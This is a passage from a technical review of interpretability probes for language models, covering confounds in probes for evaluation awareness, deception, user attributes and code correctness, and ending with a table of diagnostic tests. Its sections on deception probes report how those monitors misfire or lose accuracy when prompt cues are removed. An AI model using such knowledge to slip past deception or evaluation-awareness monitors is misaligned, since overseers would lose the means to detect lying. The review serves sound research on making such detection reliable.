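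*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter design, with 16 pairs of prompts that match in style, length and topic and differ only in wording that suggests evaluation or deployment. Prompt format therefore doesn't differ between the two classes in training, but the direction could still represent explicit mentions of tests, and estimating it from only 16 pairs leaves a lot of sampling noise. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also controls for prompt format, citing Devbunova's result.

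Deception probes have similar problems. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight existing truth, lie and deception probes, plus the chat version described above, on characters who deny basic facts. Most scored between 0.86 and 0.94 when the false answers followed a character prompt and the true ones followed a neutral prompt, but in that setup the prompt alone revealed the label. When true and false answers both followed the same character prompt, the score of a probe trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest fell from 0.862 to 0.438. The score of another probe, which read the activation after the model was asked whether it had lied, fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

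*Position* (2026), a position paper on the evidence for misalignment, tested published deception probes on sarcasm, games that call for wrong answers, and translations of someone else's deceptive line. The probes often classified these as deceptive, along with false statements by a "medieval peasant" character, which the paper counts as honest because they come from the role. Von Klinski and colleagues count a medieval physician's false statements as lies because they contradict what the model says by default. No probe can satisfy both definitions, so part of the apparent failure depends on whether the researcher wants to detect falsehood or an intention to mislead.

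In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of instruction pair used to create the training contrast explained 70.6% of the variance in deception probes' performance. They interpret this as evidence that the instructions capture deceptive intent, and recommend separate probes for separate kinds of deception. The same figure could arise if each instruction pair introduced its own confounders. Testing every probe on answers that share one prompt would help distinguish these explanations.

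Another check that takes little compute is to compare a probe's accuracy with a baseline computed from the text alone. Published probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status scored 94% to 98% on conversations with Llama-2-Chat. Garg's classifier scored 92% to 98% using short sequences from the text. The conversations came from role-play designed to reveal these attributes, so the probe scores don't show whether the model represents them.

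Matched pairs can create a new problem. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) introduced bugs into correct programs through small edits, so that each pair differed only in the bug. On one benchmark, the resulting direction separated these pairs accurately but did not transfer to choosing among complete programs written by models. The direction may have represented how unusual the edits were, or the bugs may have differed too much from the mistakes models make. A direction learned from matched pairs therefore still needs to be tested on unedited examples.

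### Symptoms, causes and tests

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drops when the background, topic or format changes | The label correlates with another feature | Cross the two features and report the worst combination |
| A nonlinear probe does much better than a linear one | The label combines two features, so the class averages cancel | Refit within subgroups, try other labels and compare class covariances |
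| AUROC is close to 0 on new data | The direction follows a feature whose relation to the label has reversed | Fit each dataset separately, compare the directions, then train on both |
| The words alone predict the label as well as the probe does | The input gives the label away | Test on data where the words alone perform at chance |
| The selected neurons change between fits | Several neurons carry nearly the same information | Resample the data, compare L1 and ridge, and report the whole group |
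| A direction separates edited pairs but fails on ordinary examples | The direction detects the edit, or the edits are unrepresentative | Hold out unedited examples |
| A probe predicts well but interventions along its direction do nothing | The probe loads on quiet components, or the network doesn't use the direction | Vary the penalty and repeat the interchanges |
| Swapping one direction has a larger effect than swapping the whole activation | The swap uses a dormant pathway, or other directions normally offset its effect | Remove the part that the next weights ignore and check the remaining effect |
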